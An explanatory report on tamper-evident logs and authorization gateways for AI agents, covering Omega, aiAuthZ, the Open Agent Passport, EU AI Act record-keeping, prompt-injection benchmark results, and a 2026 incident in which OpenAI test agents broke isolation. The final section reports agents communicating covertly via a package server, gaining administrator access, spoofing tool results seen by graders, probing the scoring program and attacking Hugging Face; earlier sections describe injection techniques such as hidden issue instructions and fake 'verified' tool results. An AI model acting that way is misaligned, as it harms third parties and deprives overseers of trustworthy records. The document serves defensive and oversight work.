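*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system that runs agents and their logger inside a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts this machine's memory, so the cloud company that owns the hardware cannot read it or change it undetected. Omega runs the language model on NVIDIA graphics processors with similar protection.

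The design has three levels of privilege inside the machine. A small "trusted monitor" has the most, followed by the software that checks each call against the owner's rules and writes the log. The agents and the model have the least privilege and no direct network access. Every outside call they make has to go through the middle level, so they cannot edit or bypass the log.

The user still needs to know that this software is really what is running. Attestation provides the evidence:

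1. Before the virtual machine starts, the processor computes a hash of the trusted monitor.
2. The monitor checks the hash of each program loaded after it and stops the start-up if one is wrong.
3. The user sends a random number. The processor signs a report that contains the monitor's hash, the random number and the hash of a new public key from Omega.
4. The user compares the hashes with the expected ones, then uses the public key to set up an encrypted channel that ends inside the protected machine.

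The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old report. When a task finishes, Omega returns the result with the relevant part of the log and a new report covering the request, the user's rules and the result.

This answers the objection well, within limits. If the operator installed a logger that left out calls, its hash would be different and the user's check would fail. The user can therefore trust that the log accurately records what Omega sent and received and omits no call those agents made. The log cannot prove what GitHub did with a request, and it does not cover calls that someone made with the same token from another machine.

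Bodea and colleagues compared Omega's speed with other ways of running the same agents:

| Compared with | Omega's time per turn |
|---|---|
| A confidential virtual machine for each agent | 5 to 20% less |
| An ordinary virtual machine for each agent | 7% more on average |
| A container for each agent | 36% more on average |

Attestation took 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent, but Omega can reuse most of these results. Extending attestation to each request and its answer added about 0.2 seconds. Checking a call against the rules took 40 milliseconds, less than 2.5% of the time the model took. Bodea and colleagues give no separate figure for logging.

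The prototype did not yet have the hardware privilege levels, and the researchers tested it without the checked start-up. They estimate that switching between levels would add at most 0.03% to the running time. But the log's credibility depends on the separation between agent and logger, which the tests did not exercise. Bodea and colleagues also used an automated prover to verify the attestation protocol. The proof shows that an accepted report comes from a genuine Omega system, but it does not rule out bugs in the logger's code.

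Users of Omega still have to trust that the AMD and NVIDIA hardware works correctly. Bodea and colleagues exclude physical attacks and side channels (leaks through signals such as timing and power use), although the cloud company has physical access to the machines. They also assume that a program keeps behaving as it did when Omega measured it. A hash identifies a program but doesn't show that it is trustworthy, so somebody independent has to read the logger's code and confirm which hash it produces.

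Omega also writes log entries in batches to save time. If the machine crashed before storing a batch, it could lose those entries, unless Omega delayed each call until its entry was stored.

### Giving the customer a copy

A company without special hardware can let its customers keep copies of the log. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) describes such a system, which Oswal and Cadeddu's company, Aurite AI, is running in a few private pilots. An agent requests permission before each action. The system adds its decision to a hash chain and signs it with a separate key for each customer. The key never leaves a key-management service. The customer can export the records and check them with independent software, without involving Aurite.

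Oswal and Cadeddu admit that an operator with access to both the database and the signing service could rewrite the history and sign it again. An earlier export held by a customer serves as an anchor because it would expose the rewrite, but it cannot expose a record that was false from the start. Omega addresses records that were false from the start, but it is harder to deploy. The two approaches would work well together.

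An export can also mislead by leaving records out, even if every record it includes is genuine. Oswal and Cadeddu require each export to state the period it covers and whether it includes every record from that period. If the software cannot determine whether the export is complete, it must answer "no", which an earlier version failed to do.

The chain records what the agent was permitted to do, so it covers intent but not outcome. The agent might not act after it receives the decision, so a record that permits an email does not prove that the agent sent it.

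Signing also slows the agents down. Each record needs the hash of the previous one, so simultaneous requests have to queue. The system could instead save each decision immediately, let the agent continue, and sign the record a little later. Oswal and Cadeddu rightly treat delaying the signature as a security decision, because until the record is signed, someone with access to the database can change it without leaving evidence.

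They also report that a program meant to check records checked nothing for fifty days while showing its status as ready. It looked healthy because it had found no errors. An owner can guard against this by regularly giving the checker a copy of the log with a deliberate error and confirming that the checker reports the error.

### What EU law requires

Sharif and Sahu both cite the EU's AI Act as a reason for better logs. Its logging duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software that screens job applicants. An agent that labels bug reports would probably not count as high-risk.

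Article 12 requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after it goes on sale, and monitor its operation. Article 19, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. According to BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's unfinished compliance notes, Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system.

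None of the three articles requires tamper-evident logs. A company could comply with their wording by keeping an ordinary log file that its own staff can edit. A seller who says these articles require hash chains or signatures is overstating the law, though both may help a company convince a regulator that its logs are genuine.

Sharif gives August 2026 as the start date for the Act's duties, but the EU has since postponed them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, they now begin on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Sharif also attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12 instead of Article 19. He cites Article 12(2) as requiring logs to follow recognised standards, but in the European Commission's *Article 12* that paragraph concerns traceability.

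Even a perfectly preserved log may record the wrong things. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs and tool calls is not enough where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. For example, a receipt that says only "approved" would not show whether Alice had read what she approved.

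### Advice from six cyber agencies

Official security advice is more specific about who should be able to touch a log. In May 2026, six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They advise organisations to:

- run agents where they have no write access to logs,
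- hold any request to delete logs until a person has approved it,
- use several independent monitoring systems to compare agents' reports with system logs, and
- make agents prove cryptographically that they are running the expected, unmodified code.

In one of their examples, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent has broad permissions, so it does both. A hash chain might have revealed the deletion afterwards, but an agent without write access to the logs could not have deleted them.

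The agencies recommend signing the commands that agents receive, but they do not ask for signed or hash-chained logs. These priorities are reasonable for most organisations, because keeping agents away from the log is cheaper than signing or hash-chaining it and prevents the most obvious tampering. However, restricting agents' access does not help an outsider who distrusts the organisation itself.

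In another example, an attacker takes over a tool used by a purchasing agent and approves payments under the agent's identity. The logs look legitimate, which delays discovery. Signing them would not help, because they accurately record requests that the attacker made.

### Deleting from a permanent record

In many circumstances, EU data protection law gives people the right to have their personal data erased. But if a company removes a customer's name from a hash-chained record, the chain breaks just as if an intruder had made the change.

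In Sharif's solution, the company replaces the record with a tombstone, a deletion notice that keeps the original's identifier, time and prev_hash and adds a field with the original's hash. An auditor's software accepts the break in the chain if this hash matches the next record's prev_hash.

A forger can do the same, because the original's hash is already in the next record, where anyone can copy it. An intruder with write access could turn the record of a leak into a tombstone, give a privacy request as the reason, and pass the check without any key. The tombstone keeps the old signature, but that signature no longer matches the new content, so it can't show whether a deletion was honest. Tombstones would be safer if a separate person, such as the company's data protection officer, had to sign each one.

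It is better to keep personal data out of the chain from the start. Sahu advises companies to record identifiers, counts and hashes instead of messages and files, partly because receipts go to outside auditors and are kept for a long time. The company can keep the messages and files in an ordinary store and delete them without altering the chain. Sharif requires the same separation for inputs and outputs.

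A hash may still count as personal data, since someone can work out a short value, such as an email address, by testing guesses. Sharif tells companies to include hashed data when they respond to erasure requests. Once the text is gone, investigators can tell from the log that the agent posted a comment on issue 42 at 10:12, but not whether the comment contained a thank-you note or a private file.

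## Authorization outside the agent's host: the aiAuthZ experiments

A log of an agent's calls is more useful if it also shows who asked for them. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway designed to identify the requester before it allows a call. Each message from a user carries proof of who sent it, and the gateway uses the sender's role to determine what the agent may do next. The gateway runs on a machine for which the agent has no credentials. It also includes a credential broker, rules about each call's arguments and a hash-chained log.

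Kodathala, who works at SportsVision AI, released the code with the results. The paper is a single-author preprint, so readers have to judge the experiments for themselves.

### Alice asks for a label

Suppose Alice owns the sorting agent and types "Label issue 42 as a bug". She shares a secret key with the gateway. Her request then goes like this:

1. Alice's chat program computes an HMAC with her key. It covers her user identifier, the session, a hash of her message, the time and a random number that the program uses only once.
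2. The gateway repeats the calculation. It also checks that the message is no more than 300 seconds old and that the random number is new, so a thief who copied the message cannot send it again.
3. The gateway ties the session to Alice, whose message was the first in it, and rejects messages from anyone else there. Her latest message becomes the active one for a limited time.
4. The model's output contains a request for the label. The runtime passes this to the gateway with the identifier of the active message. The runtime also has a token of its own, which identifies the program and never a user.
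5. The gateway finds that Alice sent the active message and applies the role rule, which lists the roles that may use each tool. By default it refuses any tool the policy does not mention.
6. It applies the argument rules, which can restrict file paths, web addresses, recipients and the size of a write.
7. It checks the rate limit for the tool. Only permitted calls count toward the limit, so an attacker cannot use it up with calls that the gateway refuses.
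8. It adds the decision to the log with a reason. If a person with a lesser role had asked for an owner's tool, the reason would be `role_not_in_allowlist:member`.
9. It returns its verdict. If the owner has set it up to forward calls, it also replaces a placeholder with the real GitHub token and makes the call.

By default, the gateway only returns a verdict and the runtime makes the call, so the runtime still needs a working token. An owner who wants the protection of a broker has to turn on forwarding.

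The runtime must also have no way to act except through the gateway. When Kodathala tested two runtimes with their built-in shell, file and web tools left on alongside the gateway, the model used those tools and never called the gateway. aiAuthZ therefore comes with a program that checks the runtime's configuration for such tools, and with a network setup in which the gateway is the agent's only route out.

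The identity check also depends on where Alice keeps her key. Kodathala assumes that nobody discloses it. If her chat program runs on the same laptop as an agent with a shell, the agent may be able to read the key and sign messages in her name.

### Erasing a message while the chain still verifies

Sharif's tombstones break the chain wherever a company erases a record, and the auditor's software has to accept the break. aiAuthZ avoids the break by keeping the message out of the chain. If mᵢ is the content behind record i, dᵢ is the decision with its reason, and H is the hash function, the hash of the record is roughly

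hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ i ‖ dᵢ ‖ H(mᵢ)).

The database stores mᵢ separately in encrypted form. When the retention period ends, the gateway clears the encrypted content but keeps the row, including H(mᵢ). An auditor can recompute hᵢ from the remaining values, so every check still succeeds. The gateway also adds a record of the erasure to the chain.

If Alice kept a copy of her message, the auditor can hash it and compare the result with H(mᵢ), even after the company has erased its own copy. Someone trying to guess a short message can check guesses the same way, a weakness this design shares with other logs that keep hashes. The logged reasons can also preserve some content. One of Kodathala's examples, `path_denied:/etc/passwd`, includes the file path the agent asked for. A path that contained a customer's name would apparently remain in the log after the erasure.

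As with any hash chain, someone who can rewrite the whole database can also rewrite the chain undetected, unless the owner has saved the chain's latest hash elsewhere.

### What an HMAC proves, and to whom

Suppose the agent pays a supplier and Alice later denies having asked for the payment. The company that runs the gateway can produce a message with a valid HMAC, but it shares her key and could have computed the HMAC itself.

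An arbitrator cannot check the HMAC without the key. He must either trust the company's report of the check or get the key from the company, which would also let him forge messages.

Kodathala chose the HMAC because it is faster and needs less key management, but recommends signatures for companies that need to convince outsiders. Speed is a weak reason, since checking a signature usually takes well under a millisecond and the model calls in the experiments took 1.1 to 12.5 seconds. The greater burden of using signatures is giving every user a private key and replacing lost ones.

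aiAuthZ also issues a receipt for each message it accepts, in the form of a QR code containing an HMAC. Kodathala describes the receipt as proof that a person authorized a specific action, which overstates it. The HMAC covers the user, the message identifier and a hash of the message, but not the tool call. If Alice wrote "pay the outstanding invoices", her receipt would not show which payments the agent made.

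On average, 94% of the QR codes still verified across eight conditions, including compression, screenshots and cropping, with 25 trials in each. Two of the 25 failed even on an untouched image. A separate Ed25519 signature over the image file failed whenever a program re-encoded the image. These results support using QR codes but not HMACs, because a QR code can hold an Ed25519 signature instead.

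### Fifteen models and eight attacks

The main experiment uses eight scenarios adapted from *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead live agents that had email, chat and shell access. Kodathala gave 15 models the tools that each attack needed and ran every scenario five times, with different settings for how much the output varies. A scenario counted as an attempt if the model requested the dangerous call in at least one of the five runs.

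This is a strict measure. If a model makes the dangerous call in one run out of five on average, and the runs are independent, the chance of recording an attempt is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

Claude Fable 5 refused all eight attacks. Claude Opus 4.8, the most expensive model per case, refused four. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash refused three each, the lowest rate among the fully tested models. Qwen3 Max refused one of the four attacks it was tested on before its provider's rate limit cut the test short.

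With only eight scenarios, each one moves a model's score by 12.5 percentage points, so the ranking is rough. Even a perfect score is statistically compatible with failing up to 31% of similar scenarios. The results still support Kodathala's modest claim that an owner cannot choose a safe model by its price.

Across all 15 models, there were 44 attempted attacks, and the gateway blocked every one. That result follows from the test's design. Kodathala told the gateway that the caller was not the owner, and the policy allowed only the owner to use the tools that the attacks required. The gateway would also have blocked harmless requests for those tools, but the test included none. Kodathala acknowledges that a policy which denies a tool will obviously block it, but argues that the policy is valuable because the outcome is the same for every model. This benefits an owner who wants to use a cheap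 model, provided the rules fit the work.

The choice of caller matters most in the two scenarios where the instructions arrive in a retrieved document. The person who asked the agent to read that document could easily be the owner, in which case the role rule would have allowed the call.

### What other tests find about the same models

*Agents of Chaos* supplied fixed attacks. Real attackers can rewrite an instruction that fails, and the measured success rate depends heavily on how many attempts they get.

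Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports some of the lowest success rates for prompt injection. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes its results on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Muse Spark, the most robust model from another company, and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios.

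Results also vary with the setting. On the Gray Swan benchmark, 0.5% of single attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded, but VentureBeat reports 7.03% in a coding environment where the attacker adapted, and 2.09% with Anthropic's extra safeguards on. In March 2026, Gray Swan published the results of a public contest that tested 13 models. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks and found weaknesses in every model.

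*BrowseSafe++* (2026) shows how much rewriting adds. The original injections succeeded on at most 4% of 1,024 browser tasks, whichever of seven models was the target. When the attacker could revise each injection up to 64 times, the success rate rose to between 31% and 95%. Four of the models that Kodathala tested also appear in one or both of these other tests:

| Model | Kodathala: scenarios with an attempt | Opus 5 system card: success within 15 attempts | *BrowseSafe++*: success within 64 attempts |
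|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 of 8 | 5.5% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 of 8 | 5.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 of 8 | 20.8% | 65.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 of 8 | – | 92.9% |

The tasks differ, so the percentages can't be compared across columns, but the ranking of the models within each column can. Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro look equally safe in the aiAuthZ test, but an adaptive attacker succeeded three times as often against Gemini. The gap is wider for attacks that change something in an application, as tool calls usually do. For these attacks, *BrowseSafe++* reports 7.9% for Sonnet 5 and 83.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

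The newest models still fail against a determined attacker. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested seven models on 100 scenarios in which the attacker wanted an unrelated and often harmless tool call. They allowed up to 320 tries per scenario and switched off the defences that Google runs outside its own models. Gemini 4 Argon resisted the attacks in 66% of scenarios, the highest rate of any model tested. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted them in 10%, and three leading open-weight models in 1% each.

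Argon's resistance depended heavily on the strength of the attacking model. It resisted every attack by three weaker Gemini models within 150 tries, but only 87% of attacks by another copy of itself. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on model hardening alone.

Other software around the model does not necessarily help. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tested defended web agents with attacks adapted to their defences, and about 92% of the attacks succeeded on average. On one type of agent, a defence called SnapGuard limited an unadapted attack to a 15.9% success rate, but the adapted attack succeeded 80.6% of the time.

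A rule that checks a recipient against a list is harder to bypass through persuasion, because the attacker's wording is not part of the check. Kodathala illustrates this by hiding one instruction to steal data in logs of about 500 to 48,000 tokens. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused the instruction in the shortest log and followed it in all the longer ones. The gateway blocked all 12 attempts made by five models, regardless of the log's length.

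### One payment in five

Kodathala also tested the gateway on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark Debenedetti and colleagues used to test CaMeL. The rules allowed payments only to known payees. The experiment used two models, Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each condition had 20 pairs of a user's task and an injected instruction.

| Model and defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
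|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, none | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Fable 5, aiAuthZ | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, none | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, aiAuthZ | 0% | 80% | 40% |

Both models already resisted the attack, so the gateway could not lower the attack's success rate. Twenty pairs are also too few to show that the attack never works, since seeing no successes is consistent with a true rate of up to 14%.

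The gateway blocked seven calls that served the attacker, including payments, changes to scheduled transfers and two password changes. This is hard to reconcile with the undefended condition, which recorded zero successful attacks. The calls may not have met AgentDojo's definition of a successful attack, or the models may have behaved differently from run to run. Kodathala credits the list of known payees for the blocks, but such a list cannot have stopped the password changes, so some other rule must have blocked those.

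The gateway refused one legitimate payment to a new payee. This refusal alone lowered the completion rate from 100% to 80%, which implies that there were only five tasks. An owner could let the agent ask for approval when a payee is new, but a person would then have to recognise fraudulent invoices.

Fable 5 completed none of its users' tasks under attack, with or without the gateway, so an attacker can stop such an agent from working even if he cannot make it pay him.

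### Nine cases and two stand-ins

aiAuthZ's distinctive feature is the check on who sent each message. To measure what it adds, Kodathala compared three sets of rules on the nine *Agents of Chaos* cases that involve authorization or excessive use of resources:

| Rules | Cases blocked |
|---|---|
| aiAuthZ, with identity and argument rules | 9 of 9 |
| Argument rules only, modelled on the Open Agent Passport | 4 of 9 |
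| Delegation tokens only, modelled on the Agent Identity Protocol | 0 of 9 |

In the five cases where the results of aiAuthZ and the argument rules differ, someone pretends to be the owner and asks for a tool the owner needs. A gateway that cannot identify the requester must either allow the tool for everyone or block it for everyone.

This is a sound argument for checking identity but a poor comparison of products. Kodathala wrote simplified versions of the other two designs instead of running their software. The delegation protocol is meant to work alongside a separate policy engine, so its score of zero is weak evidence against it. In three of the nine cases, none of the six models in a related experiment attempted the dangerous call, so "nine of nine" appears to include calls that the rules would have blocked, not only attacks that models carried out.

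Kodathala did not test CaMeL or Progent, a system that checks every tool call against rules in its own policy language. Two studies of Progent from June 2026, the month before the aiAuthZ preprint, provide stronger evidence for checking each call against rules than aiAuthZ's own tests do. *AutoDojo* (2026) started with five defences that stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's fixed attacks on an agent using GPT-4o mini. Only Progent remained effective when the attacker adapted. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), attacks on Progent succeeded 4.2% of the time before adaptation and 2.6% after.

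Progent achieved this in the second study, but the share of office tasks the agent completed fell from 56.3% to 28.5%, and each defended run needed about 15 times as many model calls. The adaptive attack was written by hand, so a stronger attacker might do better.

### The Open Agent Passport

The Open Agent Passport, described in *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026), gives each agent a signed list of what it may do, with limits such as a maximum payment. The agent runtime pauses before every tool call and submits the call to software that evaluates it and returns a signed decision. If the check is unavailable, the runtime must refuse the call. The design relies on the runtime to submit each call, so an attacker who controls the runtime can skip the check.

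Uchibeke's company, APort Technologies, tested the system with a public contest in which people tried to talk a banking agent into transferring money. None of the 879 attempts at the hardest level succeeded, and a $5,000 prize went unclaimed. At the easiest level, 74.6% of attempts succeeded.

The contrast is less impressive than it sounds because the easiest level permitted payments to anyone and the hardest permitted none. The policy determined the outcome, as it did for aiAuthZ's 44 blocked attempts. Uchibeke (2026) says so in a later paper, *APort Vault*, calling the zero "structural rather than empirical".

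That paper contains a much better test. Uchibeke replayed 4,371 attacks from the contest against 14 models, with and without the check. At the three middle levels the agent could pay approved recipients but nobody else:

| Middle levels | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Runs completed | 76,842 | 69,297 |
| Runs with a successful payment | 28,521 | 25,370 |
| Runs with a payment to a forbidden recipient | 140 | 0 |

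Here the check blocked the forbidden payments while allowing thousands of others. Many of the forbidden payments came from one trick, in which the attacker typed a fake tool result that marked the recipient as verified. Seven of the 14 models fell for it at least once. The trick didn't affect the check because the check compared the actual recipient with the approved list.

The benefit was small in this sample because the models on their own paid a forbidden recipient in only 0.18% of runs, and five models never did. One person's session produced 67 of the 140 failures. The test had no ordinary customers, so it did not measure how often the check would obstruct legitimate work. Uchibeke founded the company that sells the check, but has released the data for others to analyse.

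Kodathala claims that aiAuthZ is also far faster, with a delay of at most 0.03 milliseconds compared with a median of 53 for the Open Agent Passport. Neither figure is the delay an owner would experience. The 53 milliseconds include the server's work, about 10 of them for the signature, but not the network trip. A local version took 174 milliseconds, mostly because it started a new Python process.

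The 0.03 milliseconds reportedly includes a policy decision and two encrypted database writes. That is implausibly fast if the gateway waits for the data to reach a disk or a separate database server. The measurement may cover only the decision, or the writes may still have been in memory when the timing ended, in which case a crash could lose log entries. Either system's delay is small compared with a model call that takes seconds, so it matters more to an owner whether the log entry is safely stored before the call goes out.

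### When the injection runs under Alice's name

Alice now signs the message "Sort today's issues". The agent opens an issue in which a stranger has hidden an instruction to close every other issue. If the model follows that instruction, the runtime sends the gateway a request to close issue 43, along with the identifier of Alice's message.

The gateway finds that Alice, the owner, sent the active message. The HMAC is valid, the message is recent, and an owner may close issues, so the identity check succeeds even though Alice never asked for this. The HMAC proves that she wrote her message, but not which text in the model's context produced the tool call.

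Kodathala acknowledges this limit. The check stops an attacker who has to send messages under his own name, such as a guest who writes to a company's shared agent and claims to be the owner. It does nothing when the attacker's text reaches the agent inside a document, email or issue that an authorized user asked it to read. The attacks described in this report on agents that read GitHub issues work this second way, as does GitLost.

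An unsupervised agent has a further problem because no person sends it a message. aiAuthZ provides a "system" role for automated work, but if a program signs every request under that role, the calls that result from issues filed by strangers all have the same authority.

The argument rules and rate limits still apply, and could confine the agent to one repository or let it close no more than three issues an hour. But if Alice needs the agent to close issues, the gateway cannot tell whether she or the stranger chose which issue to close.

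A recipient list limits where an attacker can send money, but it doesn't check whether there was a reason to send it. In Uchibeke's replay, at the strictest of the three middle levels, the agent requested a payment in 79.4% of the runs without the check, nearly always to the approved recipient. The check let almost all such payments through. Some may have been proper, since the agent's instructions allowed documented transfers to that recipient, but Uchibeke did not try to judge which.

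### Permitted calls that add up to harm

Both gateways evaluate each call mainly on its own. If the limit is $500 per payment, an injected instruction can make the agent send 20 payments of $500. A daily cap prevents this because the harm is the total amount paid, which the gateway can track. Uchibeke planned such rules for the next version of the Open Agent Passport.

Other harmful combinations of allowed actions have no total to monitor. In GitLost, the agent was allowed both to read the private file and to post a comment. Kurakin and colleagues cite a ransomware attack made up of three steps that are each routine for an administrator: listing the files in a folder, encrypting them and deleting the originals.

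One remedy is to allow a call only when there is signed evidence of an earlier step. *Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) describes a policy language that can express such rules. In its example, data can be exported only after a signed statement that it has been anonymised. An owner could similarly require a signed review before any public comment. The agent cannot satisfy the rule by claiming that the step took place, because it lacks the key to sign the statement.

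Rajagopalan and Rao report that their system caught every violation in 174 test cases with no false alarms, though they also designed its policies, and Rajagopalan works for a company in this business. Someone still has to foresee a dangerous sequence before writing a rule against it.

People can also review writes before they happen. In *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the gateway turns each write into a draft by default and waits for a person to approve it. For riskier writes, it computes a hash from the tool, its arguments and the predicted effect, and refuses to proceed if any of them has changed by the time of the call. An optional check also refuses the call if the affected data has changed since the approval. For example, it would block the deletion of a folder that was empty when a person approved the deletion but now contains files.

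Under this arrangement, a reviewer would have seen the GitLost comment before the public did, but might not have recognised the leak unless the gateway also showed the earlier read from the private repository.

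## Records after an incident: OpenAI's agents in 2026 and a gap in Copilot's log

When neither a rule nor a reviewer stops a harmful call, someone has to work out afterwards what the agent did and why. Investigators had to do this for two incidents involving OpenAI's agents in 2026. How much they could work out depended mostly on who had kept which records and whether anyone had looked at them.

### The July breach of Hugging Face

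In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but many left messages for each other on an internal server that supplied software packages. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the whole incident. A second account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out the same day. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had sent two of its staff to OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate. They estimate that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over this improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack.

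Most of the evidence came from OpenAI. The main evidence was the agents' transcripts, which contain each agent's reasoning, tool calls and tool results.

| Record | Who held it | What the outside investigators had | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message board from 8 July | OpenAI | 1.2 million entries, copied on 20 July | Agents had gained administrator access to the server before the copy |
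| Message board before 6 July | OpenAI | One transcript that mentions it | OpenAI switched to a fresh server that day, though it preserved the old one's storage |
| Agents' transcripts | OpenAI | About 1,300 | No times for individual actions, missing stretches and some false tool results |
| OpenAI's security alerts and response | OpenAI | Outside the agreed scope | Outsiders could not check OpenAI's account |
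| Hugging Face's records of the intrusion | Hugging Face | Its published timeline | They cover actions, not the agents' reasons |

OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine and could redact anything that was not public. The investigators could request data but not retrieve it themselves. They spent six days on site, although METR had acknowledged that a full investigation might take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some judgement calls in drafting.

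### Checking one record against another

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test whether these were enough, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the author of only three. OpenAI found six in a more detailed search, and later estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

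OpenAI then used a simpler selection rule and supplied all 1,196 ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board's location. The investigators repeated the test with 100 new messages. They found the exact action behind 93, a likely author for six more, and neither for the last one.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in this set wrote well over 95% of the messages. That is slightly too confident, because with one failure in a sample of 100, the missing share could still be as high as 4.7%, at 95% confidence. But the improvement is clear, and the investigators did not have to rely on OpenAI's word. If OpenAI had withheld many relevant transcripts, many messages on the board would have had no author in the set.

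The test would miss an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board, because the agent would have left no message to trace and the search rule would not have selected its transcript. To find such an agent, someone would have to start from Hugging Face's logs and look for the OpenAI transcript behind each request. OpenAI says it matched credentials, a server name and an outside account with Hugging Face's findings, but it does not describe a request-by-request comparison.

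### Missing times, lost hours and false results

The transcripts had approximate start and end times, but no times for the actions in between. The investigators looked for moments when an agent happened to see a clock, for instance by running a command that prints the date, and estimated the rest. If step a happened at time tₐ and step b at time t_b, they placed a step k between them at

t_k = tₐ + (t_b − tₐ) × (k − a) / (b − a).

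If step 100 happened at 10:00 and step 200 at 11:00, the estimated time for step 150 would be 10:30, even if step 120 alone had taken 40 minutes. The investigators checked this method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls and found the estimates quite accurate in most cases.

The agents' containers sometimes reset, which erased recent steps from both the transcript and the agent's memory. One agent later found messages on the board that it had sent but could not remember. Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets erased the record of 3 to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board.

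False tool results are a more serious problem for anyone who relies on transcripts. Some agents interfered with the software that carried out their commands, so the transcript showed one command when a different one had run. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". The investigators found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. The cases they found were all small and obvious. However, their search missed at least one agent they knew had done it, and they could not rule out subtler ones.

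OpenAI, however, reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. The two statements may be compatible if OpenAI means that no agent changed a log after it was saved, since Wijk and colleagues found no successful case of that either. But they believe a grader would have read the same kind of transcript they had, including false results, so OpenAI's statement doesn't establish that graders saw accurate records.

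OpenAI's report does not mention hash chains, signatures or outside anchors for any of these records. Agents had administrator access to the server before OpenAI copied the message board, so the investigators could not rule out changes to the board, though they thought significant changes unlikely. If OpenAI had anchored a hash of the board every hour, the investigators could have checked whether the messages from 8 to 13 July had been altered. Anchoring would not have helped with the false tool results, which were already false when the transcripts recorded them.

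### Why the agents joined in

Hugging Face could see what the intruding agent did on the company's systems. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. The transcripts gave investigators much better evidence of motive, because they could see which agent wrote a message, which agents read it, and how those agents responded.

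The investigators had a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the board during the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as seeking information about the program that would score their tests, and 25 as following an assignment from another agent or a division of labour. Those assignments, which server logs alone would not have revealed, resemble prompt injection because the agents had no authority to give each other orders.

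The investigators had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out deliberate deception. The two reports also differ on motive, with OpenAI describing agents looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think most were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. More published evidence supports the second explanation, but Wijk and colleagues did not have time to inspect the classifications in detail.

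### Alerts that did not stop the tests

OpenAI had noticed parts of the problem weeks before the breach. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board and also found instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the responders correctly traced the activity to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the package server to communicate. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

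On 5 July, after the server had failed, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed the tests on 7 July. The managers responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed and failed to act on. OpenAI failed to act on the alert of 27 June but did not miss it, because its staff had read the evidence and understood where it came from.

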